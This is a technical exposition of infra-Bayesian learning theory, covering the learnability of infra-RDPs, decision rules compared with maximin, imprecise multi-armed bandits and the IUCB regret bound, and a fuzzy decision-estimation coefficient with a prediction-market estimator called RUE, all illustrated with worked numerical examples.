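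The closest public result seems to be in *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*. It concerns infra-RDPs, the infra-Bayesian version of regular decision processes. These also have finitely many states, but the action and observation determine the next state, so an agent that assumes a hypothesis can track the current state. The result covers the "sharp" case, in which a hypothesis specifies which observations are possible in each state after each action but not their probabilities, so a single observation that the hypothesis rules out refutes it.

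The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior over them. It discards those that its experience has refuted and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, breaking ties at random according to the prior. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation refutes the hypothesis, then repeats the process. If one of the hypotheses is true, the agent earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees in the limit as γ tends to 1.

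A rough count shows why this works. The agent never discards the true hypothesis, so it always follows one that guarantees at least as much reward. Until that hypothesis is refuted, the agent gets the guaranteed reward, even if the hypothesis is false. The agent can lose a limited amount of reward at each refutation, because it has to abandon its plan and return to a starting point, but each refutation permanently removes a hypothesis. With 20 hypotheses and a loss of at most 50 per refutation, the total loss stays below 1,000, which is under 1% of the maximum reward for an agent with a horizon of 100,000 steps.

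The same essay extends the result to an infinite class by lengthening the list as γ grows, similar to the proof for countable classes. It states the extension for all sharp infra-RDPs, but the essay's earlier assumption that hypotheses are resettable is still needed, because heaven and hell are also sharp infra-RDPs and no agent can learn that pair.

Two difficulties separate this result from Kosoy's theorem. First, if hypotheses include probabilities, one surprising observation rarely refutes them, so the agent needs a statistical test, which nature may try to manipulate. Second, in an infra-POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and may not know when it has returned to the start.

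### Does learnability favor worst-case reasoning?

So far, the agent has judged policies by their worst case. Kosoy has also asked which other decision rules would keep natural classes learnable.

Decision rules can be compared on the k actions and observations that start at a random time step, with later steps less likely according to γ. Under a given law, each policy produces a credal set Θ of distributions over these sequences. A decision rule is a continuous function D that gives each credal set a score, and the agent picks the policy with the highest score. Maximin is the rule D(Θ) = min_{θ∈Θ} E_θ[r]. A class is learnable for a rule D if some family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score under every law in the class as γ tends to 1.

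Kosoy finds that maximin is not the only rule that works. Another is to mix the best case with the worst,

D(Θ) = t · max_{θ∈Θ} E_θ[r] + (1−t) · min_{θ∈Θ} E_θ[r]

for any t between 0 and 1. Infra-bandits show how one agent can do well on both terms. An agent that pulls the arm with the best running average gets at least about the maximin value if nature is hostile. If nature instead gives the most promising arm its highest possible reward every time, the agent notices and stays with that arm. No policy can do better on either term, so the same strategy learns for every t.

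Rules that add the minima of two different rewards are not learnable in general. Suppose a bird wants seeds and water, and scores a policy by the lowest expected number of seeds per press plus the lowest expected number of drops. Lever 2 releases a seed with probability 0.3 and a drop with probability 0.3. Lever 1 always releases exactly one item, under one of three possible laws: the item is always a seed, it is always a drop, or nature chooses each time.

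Under either of the first two laws, lever 1 scores 1 and lever 2 scores 0.6, so a bird that learns both laws must stay with lever 1 whether it keeps getting seeds or keeps getting drops. But the third law allows both outcomes. Since lever 1 may then release only drops or only seeds, the lowest number of seeds and the lowest number of drops are both close to 0. The bird therefore scores about 0 under the third law, although it could have scored 0.6 by staying with lever 2. No bird can learn all three laws by this rule. A bird that applied maximin to the total number of items would avoid this problem, because lever 1 gives one item per press under every law.

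Another group of rules never lowers a credal set's score when the set grows. These seem to be learnable too, but Kosoy considers them uninteresting because they amount to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent. Kosoy posed the open problem of whether any other continuous rules are learnable. Any such rules could lead to useful generalizations of infra-Bayesianism. If none exist, learnability would provide a new kind of argument for maximin, since, as far as Kosoy knows, the standard axiomatic approaches to decision theory do not use learnability as a criterion.

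Even then, the argument would allow every mixture with t between 0 and 1, including the fully optimistic rule at t = 1, so it would not single out maximin. The reason to prefer maximin (t = 0) is still that only the worst case gives a guarantee.

### Hypotheses beyond credal sets

Appel and Kosoy's 2020 essays define learnability for general infradistributions, whose members can have a scale and an offset as well as a distribution. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, part of that series, proves that infra-Bayes-optimal policies for a prior over a learnable countable class also learn the class in this general setting. The proof follows the three steps above, except that a mixture of general hypotheses may need rescaling and shifting before it counts as a hypothesis. This adjustment changes every policy's score in the same way, so the same policy remains optimal.

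The theorem assumes that the class is learnable and does not identify any learnable non-crisp class. Appel and Kosoy left learnability and infra-POMDPs for later work. Kosoy has since said that progress on learning points towards *affine* hypotheses, which are even narrower than credal sets and are defined by linear equations, such as the condition that two outcomes are equally likely.

General infradistributions allow hypotheses about predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. A law can represent this by letting nature choose the prediction and counting a wrong prediction as the maximum reward for the agent. Because nature minimizes the reward, it always predicts correctly. The agent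 is therefore guaranteed $1 million if it takes the opaque box alone, but only $1,000 if it takes both. If the problem repeats and this law is in the class, any agent whose regret vanishes must take the opaque box alone in nearly every round.

Low regret doesn't always lead to the best choice in such problems. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. Nature can predict that the agent would take both boxes, in which case the large one stays empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong. Being willing to leave the $1,000 therefore doesn't improve the agent's guaranteed payoff, and an agent that would take both boxes has no regret. If the predictor sometimes fills the large box by mistake, the agent gets chances to prove it wrong. Over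 enough rounds, the optimal policy is then to leave the $1,000 when the large box is full.

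## How fast can an agent learn when each arm has a set of possible distributions?

The running-average strategy for infra-bandits tries every arm many times, so it doesn't work when the arms form a continuum. For example, a controller that can set a traffic light to any duration between 10 and 90 seconds will never try most durations. To learn at a reasonable rate, an agent has to use what it observes on one arm to draw conclusions about the others, which is possible only if the class of laws has some structure.

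In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2024 thesis that became a journal paper in 2025, Kosoy assumes that each law is a set of linear equations with unknown coefficients. An agent can then keep its maximin regret over T rounds from growing faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

### Linear laws

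In Kosoy's setting, the outcome y of pulling an arm x is a list of numbers, and the reward is a known function r(x, y). In the traffic example, y lists the number of trips on each of the three roads, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

A law is linear if each of its credal sets contains exactly the distributions whose mean outcome m satisfies certain linear equations, written together as

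F(x, θ, m) = 0

Here θ is a vector of unknown parameters, and each value of θ gives one law. F is linear in θ and linear in m, but it can depend on the arm in any continuous way. The parameter space has D_Z dimensions, and there are D_W equations.

The traffic law has two equations, so D_W is 2. One sets the expected traffic on the crossing road to c, and the other sets the expected total of beach and cinema trips to ℓ. Writing the equations in the required form takes three parameters (c, ℓ and a common scale factor), so D_Z is 3.

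A controller that knew both constants could work out the best guarantee. A driver who reaches a light at a random moment finds it red with probability equal to the red share of the cycle, and then waits for half the red period on average. If every cycle lasts 60 seconds and the light is red for t of them, the average wait is t²/120 seconds. Nature decides how the leisure trips divide, and its worst choice is to send them all through the junction with the longer red light. If ℓ is 0.8 and c is 0.2, the best guarantee comes from giving the leisure roads 20 seconds of red at both junctions and the crossing road 40 seconds. The total wait is then the same however the leisure trips divide.

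Kosoy's assumption allows for the possibility that drivers may change their behavior abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold. Only the equations have to vary smoothly with the arm, and nature can do anything that satisfies them.

### Why the agent needs to see more than its reward

When the reward is the only outcome the agent sees, a linear equation on its mean either fixes the mean, which makes the problem an ordinary bandit, or does not restrict it, which leaves nothing to learn. The natural way to describe an arm with a mean reward of at least 0.4 is an inequality, but Kosoy's framework excludes inequalities because classes of them can be extremely slow to learn.

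For example, let the arms and hypotheses be points on the unit sphere in d+1 dimensions. Under hypothesis h, arm a gives a reward of at least h·a, the cosine of the angle between them. The best arm is h itself, which guarantees a reward of 1. Suppose that every arm outside a small cap around h, where h·a is at most 1−ε, gives a reward of exactly 1−ε. These rewards satisfy all the lower bounds. The agent gets the same reward from almost every arm, and each pull rules out only the hypotheses in a small cap around the arm pulled.

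The number of caps needed to cover the sphere grows as ε^(−d/2). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, an agent may need billions of pulls before it finds the right cap, and its average regret stays at about 0.01 until then. If each arm a instead gave a reward of exactly h·a, eleven pulls in independent directions would determine h.

When outcomes carry more information than the reward, an equation about their probabilities can allow a range of average rewards. In the earlier example, an arm yields a red ticket, a blue ticket or nothing, and either ticket gives a reward of 1. A law that fixes the probability of a red ticket at 0.4 and leaves the probability of a blue ticket open guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and allows anything up to 1. The agent can test this law by counting red tickets, however often blue ones appear.

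Even an agent that observes only its reward can record the square and higher powers of the reward as extra outcomes. A law can then specify the mean of the squared reward, for example, without specifying the mean reward.

### The IUCB algorithm

In the simplest case, there is no noise, so every outcome satisfies the true law's equations. The agent can then use the same method as for sharp infra-RDPs. It follows the unrefuted hypothesis with the highest maximin value, and loses reward only in rounds that refute it.

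In such a round, the outcome violates the equations of the selected hypothesis. Because F is linear in θ, the hypotheses that satisfy the equations for a given arm and outcome lie in a subspace. The selected hypothesis lies outside that subspace, so the remaining hypotheses span at least one dimension fewer than before. The dimension can drop at most D_Z times, so the agent has at most D_Z disappointing rounds, regardless of how nature plays or how many arms there are.

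With random outcomes, only the means have to satisfy the equations, and a single outcome proves little. Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB or IUCB (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"), therefore pulls the same arm repeatedly and uses the average:

1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
2. Select the hypothesis in the set with the highest maximin value, and the arm that attains it.
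3. Pull this arm repeatedly and keep the average outcome ȳ. After each pull, find the subspace V of parameter vectors that fit the average exactly, so that F(x, θ, ȳ) = 0. Stop after τ pulls if some hypothesis in the confidence set is at least 2(D_Z+1)η/√τ away from V.
4. Remove every hypothesis that is more than η/√τ away from V, and go back to step 2.

The number η sets the margin for random noise, and Kosoy chooses it large enough that noise is unlikely ever to push the true law outside the margin. Under the stopping rule, the agent updates only when it can narrow the confidence set a lot. With D_Z = 10, for example, it updates only if some hypothesis is at least 22 times as far from V as the margin allows.

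A traffic controller that uses IUCB begins with the most optimistic hypothesis, under which there is hardly any traffic and nobody waits. It keeps the corresponding light settings until the trip counts clearly contradict that hypothesis, then discards every pair of constants far from the observed averages. It adds the beach and cinema trips together, so how they are split doesn't affect which hypotheses it keeps.

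Nature can prevent an update by producing outcomes that fit every hypothesis in the confidence set, including the selected one. The agent then gets about as much reward as the selected hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true law guarantees. Nature can push the reward well below the selected hypothesis's guarantee only by producing outcomes that help the agent narrow the set. An agent may therefore have almost no regret even if it pulls one arm for a million rounds and never identifies the true law.

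### How geometry affects the rate

Two numbers, S and R, determine how well this works for a given class. They describe how errors carry over between outcomes and hypotheses.

For one arm and one law, the solutions of the equations form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface. The possible mean outcomes are the part of this surface inside the region D of all outcomes. If D is a disc and the surface is a line, S is the sine of the angle at which the line crosses the edge of the disc. In general, one takes a point on the surface but outside D, and divides its distance from D by its distance from the part of the surface inside D. S is the lowest value of this ratio over all such points, all arms and all laws in the class.

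A line through the centre of the disc gives S = 1. If the disc has radius 1, S is 0.6 for a line 0.8 from the centre, about 0.14 for a line 0.99 from the centre, and 0 for a tangent.

Near-tangency is a problem because an outcome can almost satisfy the equation and still be far from any outcome the law allows. Suppose the line touches the disc at its highest point, so that point is the only mean outcome the law allows. A point on the edge of the disc 0.1 to the left is only 0.005 below the line. If the reward falls towards the left, nature can reduce it by 0.1 per round while the average outcome violates the equation by only 0.005, so the agent gathers evidence against the law slowly.

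Many natural laws are far from tangency. When there are finitely many outcomes, S = 1 for a law that fixes either the probability of one event or one conditional probability. If a law fixes the probabilities of k events that can occur in any combination, S is at least 1/k.

R measures how far an error in the average outcome can shift the agent's estimate of θ. It is large when the equations respond strongly to some parameters and weakly to others. Suppose there is one equation, and for each arm an invertible linear map turns θ into the equation's coefficients. With suitable scaling, R is at most the largest condition number of these maps. A map's condition number is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. For example, a map that stretches one direction by 10 and shrinks another to a tenth has a condition number of at least 100. Multiplying an equation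 by a constant can change R without changing the law, so the best scaling is the one that makes R smallest. In an ordinary stochastic linear bandit, where each arm's mean reward is a linear function of θ, R is at most 2 and S is 1.

The thesis gives examples whose lower bounds rule out any power-law regret bound that leaves out R or S. Kosoy notes that a considerable gap remains between these lower bounds and the powers in the upper bound. It is also unknown whether the number of equations D_W has to appear in the bound.

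### The regret bound

The main theorem assumes that the reward is a convex function of the outcome, and that it changes by no more than the distance between two outcomes. Distances are on a scale where no two outcomes are more than 2 apart. Let C be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. For every law in the class, the expected maximin regret of IUCB over T rounds is then at most

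Õ( R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T + D_Z² · C )

This is a uniform bound. A similar bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, with an extra factor of √ln(1/δ), which is only about 3.7 when δ is one in a million. The number of arms does not appear, because IUCB only pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis.

The proof first bounds the noise. While the agent repeats one arm, nature can switch to a different distribution at every pull. But the mean of each distribution satisfies the same linear equations, so any average of these means does too, and the average outcome deviates from the equations only by chance. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which holds even when each distribution depends on the full history, these deviations shrink as 1/√τ. The true law therefore stays in the confidence set with high probability.

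It follows that the selected hypothesis has a maximin value at least as high as the true law's. The agent earns less than this value only to the extent that the average outcome is far from what the hypothesis allows. Until the final pull on an arm, the stopping rule keeps this distance small. A run of τ pulls therefore costs at most about

(D_Z · η / S) · √τ + C

where the C covers the final pull, and η is proportional to R · D_W^(5/6) apart from a logarithmic factor.

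The number of runs that can add much regret is also limited, to about D_Z² · log T. Each update narrows the confidence set in some direction by a factor of at least 2(D_Z+1), and Kosoy shows that this usually removes at least 13% of the volume of the set's convex hull. Once the set is negligibly thin in one direction, Kosoy ignores that direction and measures volume in the remaining ones.

Finally, if m runs share T rounds, the sum of √τ over the runs is at most √(mT), which it reaches when the runs are equally long. For example, a hundred equal runs in a million rounds give 100 · √10,000 = 10,000. With m of order D_Z², the sum is of order D_Z · √T. The stopping rule contributes another factor of D_Z, so the regret bound grows with D_Z². Appel and Kosoy later used a different method to reduce this factor to D_Z, which is the best possible dependence for ordinary linear bandits.

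Kosoy's thesis also has a better bound when a gap separates the best arm from the others, and the reasoning above suggests why. Suppose that whenever IUCB selects an arm that is suboptimal under the true law, the selected hypothesis has a maximin value at least g above the true one. Over a run of τ pulls, the agent falls short of the hypothesis's value by at most about k√τ in total, where k is the product of the factors in front of √τ above. Its regret against the true law is then at most k√τ − gτ, which is at most k²/(4g) for any τ. Since only about log T runs add regret, total regret grows only as a power of log T.

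This argument needs more than a large gap between the best arm and the others under the true law. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, while under the true law the ticket arm gives red tickets with probability 0.2 and leaves the probability of blue tickets unspecified. The safe arm's guarantee is higher by 0.3. But nature can give blue tickets with probability just below 0.3, so the ticket arm pays slightly less than 0.5 on average. If the class also contains laws under which red and blue tickets together have probability slightly above 0.5, the agent has to keep testing the ticket arm to rule them out. Nature can make the total regret from these tests almost √T.

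### A patient with three symptoms

One of Kosoy's examples is detailed enough to put numbers into the bound. Each month, a doctor chooses the doses of several medicines for a patient who may have any combination of symptoms A, B and C. Past studies show how the probability of A depends on the doses, apart from one unknown number that varies between patients. They also show the probability of C for each of the four combinations of A and B, again apart from one unknown number per combination. Symptom B may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the law does not constrain it.

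The worst case can be that the patient does not have B. Suppose that B reduces the reward by 1 and C reduces it by 5, and that under some treatment the probability of C is 0.5 without B and 0.2 with it. The expected reduction is 2.5 without B and 2 with it, so the doctor should assume that B will be absent when judging this treatment.

There are five unknown numbers. Each takes up two dimensions of the parameter space and adds one equation, so D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5. S is 1, because the law goes through the symptoms in order and either fixes each conditional probability or leaves it open. R is at most 12. The coefficient of √T is then

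12 · 10² · 5^(5/6) ≈ 4,600

Without constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret is 4,600/√T. It falls below 1 only after about 21 million rounds, or 1.8 million years of monthly treatment, and below 0.1 only after about 2 billion rounds.

If the reward depends only on the symptoms, the theorem's assumptions limit the reward's range to 2, so no agent can lose more than 2 per round. A bound of 1 is still half that maximum, and the bound is uninformative for the first 5 million rounds. The theorem's full formula gives a much weaker bound. It leaves one constant in η unspecified, and even if that constant is 1, the bound on average regret stays above 1 for about 30 trillion rounds.

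IUCB may not need this long, because the proof allows for the worst case at every step and the real regret could be far smaller. But no method could learn much about one patient in a few months. Even estimating a single probability to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 observations, or 33 years of monthly visits. The example is useful mainly for showing how the parameters work.

The theorem does establish how the need for data grows. Doubling the number of dimensions multiplies the coefficient by four, whereas an exponential bound might square it. Adding more medicines does not change the coefficient, as long as the number of unknown parameters stays the same.

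This advantage matters only when there are very many arms. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, needs no hypotheses, and its regret with K arms is of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. This is lower than 4,600√T for any K below about 21 million. If ten dose levels per medicine are enough, Exp3 has the better guarantee with seven medicines (10 million arms), but IUCB has the better guarantee with eight (100 million arms).

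### What the agent has to compute

Kosoy's theorem limits the number of rounds but not the computing time. To select a hypothesis, IUCB must search through all laws and arms while allowing for nature's worst response to each. Kosoy and Pathak identify a special case in which an agent can choose in polynomial time and still have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the arms and outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear in both, and each law's equations are linear in the arm and in the mean outcome. The class must also exclude laws whose S is below a fixed cutoff.

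The agent keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen nature produce, rather than a set of possible laws. It selects the arm with the best worst case over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. If nature produces a new combination, the ellipsoid grows. The agent never has to learn about options that nature does not use.

In the simpler version of the algorithm, the agent pulls an arm n times before checking whether the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid needs to grow only about log n times, and each time may add up to n to the regret. Each remaining block of n pulls adds about √n. Over T rounds, the total regret is about n + T/√n. The best choice of n makes this about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds.

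The faster version considers all outcomes but penalizes those that look unfamiliar. It checks the average after every pull, so it can abandon a bad arm after a few pulls instead of waiting for the end of a block. This reduces the regret to √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the special case includes ordinary linear bandits.

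Small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, such as the patient's eight combinations of symptoms. Eight outcomes may still be manageable, since the hardness result concerns how computing time grows as problems get larger. The problem also becomes hard if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces.

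In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm for a known law is easy, but learning which law is true is still computationally hard.

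## Is there a general measure of how hard a class is to learn?

IUCB works only for laws made of linear equations, and the running-average strategy works only when there are few arms. A general theory would show how fast an agent can learn any given class of laws. Classical reinforcement learning has such a theory, built on a number called the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), and Appel and Kosoy extend it to laws.

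### The classical coefficient

A round is useful to an agent if it earns nearly the best possible reward or learns something that will help later. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures how much regret the agent may have to accept in a round where it learns almost nothing.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) defines such a measure through a one-round game. The agent has a forecast Q, which gives a distribution Q(a) over observations for each action a, and it chooses a distribution p over actions. An opponent then looks for a hypothesis in the class H under which p earns much less than the best action, but gains little from a hypothesis that p's actions would soon distinguish from the forecast.

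The game measures the difference between two distributions by their squared Hellinger distance. For a finite list of observations o, this is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ_o √(μ(o) · ν(o))

D² is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no outcome in common. (Foster and colleagues leave out a factor of ½, so their values are twice as large.) For two coins whose chances of heads are 0.5 and 0.7, D² is about 0.021. Telling two distributions apart takes roughly 1/D² observations, or about 50 flips for these coins.

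Appel and Kosoy start from a later version by Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, which sets a strict limit on the distance:

dec_ε(H, Q) = min_p max_{M∈H} { max f^M − E_{a∼p}[f^M(a)] : E_{a∼p}[D²(Q(a), M(a))] ≤ ε² }

The expression before the colon is the agent's regret under M, where f^M(a) is the expected reward of action a. The condition after the colon restricts the opponent to choices of M that closely match the forecast. The coefficient of the whole class, dec_ε(H), is the value for the worst forecast.

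An ordinary bandit with A arms shows how this leads to a regret bound. Suppose the forecast success rate is 0.5 for every arm. For any p, the agent pulls at least one arm with probability at most 1/A. The opponent can pick a hypothesis that raises this arm's success rate by Δ without changing the others. The average squared distance is then about Δ²/(2A), so Δ can be as large as about ε√(2A). The DEC is therefore of order ε√A. If ε is 1/√T, multiplying the DEC by T rounds gives √(AT), the known rate for such bandits.

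Foster and colleagues proved in 2023 that this works for any class, up to logarithmic factors and under mild technical conditions. No algorithm can have regret much below T · dec_ε(H) at ε ≈ 1/√T. Their algorithm has regret of about T · dec_ε(H) at a larger value, ε ≈ √(Est/T). Est measures how hard it is to learn accurate forecasts, and for a finite class it is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

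The factor Est can matter. In a d-dimensional linear bandit, the DEC gives a lower bound of √(dT), but the best achievable regret is of order d√T. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, explain that the DEC measures the difficulty of exploration but not of estimation. They add a second measure, the fractional covering number, which closes the gap up to polynomial factors when the class of hypotheses is convex.

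### From single distributions to credal sets

Appel and Kosoy make three changes to the classical definition. They begin with the distance, because a forecast and a law can now both be sets. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is

D(Ψ → Φ) = max_{μ∈Ψ} min_{ν∈Φ} D(μ, ν)

This distance is one-sided. It is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ, even if Φ is much larger. Suppose the forecast for an arm is a success rate of exactly 0.8, and a law requires a rate of at least 0.7. The distance from the forecast to the law is zero, as it should be. A constant rate of 0.8 satisfies the law, so no amount of data that fits the forecast could count against it. A two-sided distance would be positive, because the law also allows an arm that always succeeds.

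The regret term also changes, from max f^M − f^M(a) to max f^M − f^Q(a). Under a law, f^M(a) is only the worst-case reward of an action, and the actual reward may be higher. In the earlier two-arm example, M₁ allows arm b any success rate from 0.2 to 0.9. If nature keeps it at 0.9, an agent that pulls b loses nothing relative to the maximin value of 0.6, but the old formula would count 0.4 of regret per pull. The agent does not know what nature is choosing, so the new formula uses the forecast reward, f^Q(a), in place of the real one. The analysis then has to show separately that the forecasts are not too high.

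Finally, Appel and Kosoy soften the cutoff at ε. Under a strict cutoff, a law slightly too far from the forecast places no restriction at all on the agent's choice. But the true law may well be too far away in some rounds, since an estimator is accurate only on the whole. Appel and Kosoy could not prove a regret guarantee for those rounds with the strict version. In their *fuzzy DEC*, the opponent spreads weights w over the laws, with a total of at most 1:

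dec_ε(H, Q) = min_p max_w { E_{M∼w, a∼p}[max f^M − f^Q(a)] : E_{M∼w, a∼p}[D²(Q(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε² }

A law at twice the permitted squared distance can still have a weight of one half, so half its regret counts. From here on, "DEC" means this version.

A small case shows the effect. A safe arm always pays 0.5, and arm b pays 1 on success. The class has two laws: one leaves b open, and the other, the high law, requires b to succeed with probability at least 0.7. Suppose the forecast for b is 0.3 and ε² is 0.001. If the agent pulls b with probability p, its forecast reward is 0.5 − 0.2p. Its regret is 0.2p under the open law and 0.2 + 0.2p under the high law. The squared distance is zero for the open law and about 0.083p for the high law, so the opponent can give the high law a weight of at most about 0.012/p. Putting the remaining weight on the open law makes the total

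0.2p + 0.0024/p

This is lowest at p ≈ 0.11, where it is about 0.044. The agent therefore pulls b in about one round in nine, although it expects b to be the worse arm. With a strict cutoff, it could pull b in only 1.2% of rounds, because this rate is just enough to exclude the high law from the calculation.

In a penalized version of the DEC game, the opponent may use any law, but its score is reduced by λ times the squared distance between that law and the forecast. In the classical theory, the strict DEC and this penalized version are not equivalent. For a compact class of laws, however, the fuzzy DEC equals the minimum over λ of the penalized value (or zero, if that is higher) plus λε², where λ acts as the exchange rate between information and regret.

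Appel and Kosoy also prove that the worst forecast for a class can always be one that gives a single distribution for each action. An agent facing credal sets can therefore make ordinary probabilistic forecasts without worsening its regret bound.

### Turning forecasts into decisions

The DEC describes a single round. To get a bound over T rounds, Appel and Kosoy adapt an algorithm from Foster and colleagues called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. It relies on a separate estimator for its forecasts, and in each round it does the following:

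1. Get a forecast Q_t from the estimator for every action.
2. Drop every law whose squared distances from past forecasts, averaged over the agent's action probabilities, add up to more than a limit β.
3. Find the distribution p_t that minimizes the DEC for the forecast Q_t and the remaining laws, with ε = √(β/T).
4. Draw an action from p_t, and pass the observation to the estimator.

This version needs to know T in advance. Restarting it with a doubled horizon each time removes the requirement at little cost.

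The estimator has to satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the agent and nature do. An *inaccuracy bound* β limits the total squared distance from the forecasts to any true law M:

Σ_t E_{a∼p_t}[D²(Q_t(a) → M(a))] ≤ β

An *optimism bound* α limits how far the forecast rewards exceed the real ones, where θ_t is what nature actually does in round t:

Σ_t E_{a∼p_t}[f^{Q_t}(a) − f^{θ_t}(a)] ≤ α

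In the classical theory, accurate forecasts cannot be very optimistic, because each hypothesis allows only one distribution. Appel and Kosoy give an example of how this fails for laws. Suppose the true law guarantees that an arm returns at least 0.7, the arm really returns 0.8, and the estimator keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast lies inside the credal set, so its inaccuracy is zero, but its optimism grows by 0.1 per round.

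Such an error can cause large losses. If the law also guarantees 0.85 from a second arm, an agent that trusts the forecast of 0.9 stays with the first arm and loses 0.05 per round, and its observations never contradict the law. Low optimism is not enough either. The inaccuracy bound is needed to rule out an estimator that always forecasts a reward of zero, which is never optimistic but gives the agent no information about which law is true.

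With both bounds, the regret of E2D against every law M in the class satisfies

REG(E2D, M, T) ≤ 2T · dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

The proof splits each round's regret in two. One part is the forecast reward minus the real reward, which adds up to at most α. The other part is the maximin value of M minus the forecast reward. If M's average squared distance from the forecast in round t is d_t, the opponent in the DEC game can give M a weight of 1, or of ε²/d_t if that is smaller. This part of the regret is therefore at most

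dec_ε(H) · (1 + d_t/ε²)

Over T rounds the distances d_t add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the total is at most 2T · dec_ε(H). The last term, 2Tδ, covers the chance that one of the estimator's bounds fails, in which case the agent could incur the maximum regret.

The argument shows why the cutoff had to be soft. In a round where the forecast is far from the true law, the agent's regret can be large, but it is at most proportional to the forecast's error, and the estimator's total error is limited.

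### An estimator that works like a prediction market

A Bayesian forecast averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. A law has no single prediction to average, so Appel and Kosoy built a different estimator, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE). It works like a prediction market in which each law has a bettor and the market price is the forecast. A bettor's share of the total wealth acts like a posterior weight.

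For each action, RUE chooses the forecast that minimizes the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' objections. For a law's bettor, the objection is twice the squared distance from the forecast to the law's credal set. After an observation o, RUE multiplies that bettor's wealth by

√(μ(o)/Q(o)) + D²(Q → M)

where μ is the member of the credal set closest to the forecast Q.

Suppose a law requires outcome 1 to have a probability of at least 0.7, and the market price of outcome 1 is 0.5. The closest distribution in the credal set gives outcome 1 a probability of exactly 0.7, and D² is 0.021. RUE multiplies the bettor's wealth by √(0.7/0.5) + 0.021 ≈ 1.204 if outcome 1 occurs, and by √(0.3/0.5) + 0.021 ≈ 0.796 if outcome 0 occurs.

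At the market's odds, these two factors average to 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average if the price is right. If the true chance of outcome 1 is 0.7, the bettor gains about 8% per round on average, and if it is 0.9, about 16%. If the market price had been 0.8, which the law allows, both factors would have been 1, because a bettor risks money only at prices that its law rules out.

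The bettors' gains and losses always cancel out. For example, if a second bettor is equally rich and its law requires a probability of at most 0.3, the compromise forecast is 0.5. When one bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.204, the other's is multiplied by 0.796, so their total wealth stays the same. Appel and Kosoy prove that this holds for any number of bettors and every outcome, because the forecast minimizes a smooth convex function.

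So the market cannot keep contradicting a true law, because the law's bettor would keep making money until it owned more than all the wealth in the market. This holds even though nature can choose any member of the credal set in every round and can react to the past. The bettor bases its position on the member closest to the forecast, and because the set is convex, nature cannot hurt the bettor by choosing a different member.

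The market has two more bettors. A *pessimistic bettor* makes money whenever rewards are lower than forecast. Each round, RUE multiplies this bettor's wealth by 1 + c × (forecast reward − real reward), where c is the small constant √(ln 2/T). In the example where the arm returns 0.8 and the forecast stays at 0.9, this bettor would own the whole market in under 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, so the price has to come down before then. A *uniform bettor*, whose law makes all observations equally likely, has a tiny share of the wealth and serves only to keep every price above zero, so that the algorithm never divides by zero.

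Suppose the pessimistic bettor starts with almost half of the wealth and the laws' bettors share the other half equally. For a finite class with |H| laws and a finite set of observations, RUE then satisfies

β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ)

α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

The inaccuracy bound does not grow with time and is close to the classical bound for Bayesian updating. With 1,000 laws and δ = 0.01, β is about 12.2. A price of 0.5 that contradicts a true law by the amount in the example adds 0.021 to the inaccuracy, so it can last at most about 580 rounds. The optimism bound grows, but only as √T. With the same δ, total optimism over 10,000 rounds is at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

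RUE is closely related to Garrabrant induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant induction also sets market prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its traders include every strategy a computer can carry out efficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. RUE's much smaller set of bettors makes it possible to prove bounds for a finite number of rounds.

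### Infinite classes

The bound on β is useless if |H| is infinite, but finitely many laws can often cover an infinite class. The *covering number* N(ρ) is the smallest number of laws such that every law in the class is within Hellinger distance ρ of one of them for every action. This distance is two-sided, so two laws are close only if their credal sets are nearly the same for every action.

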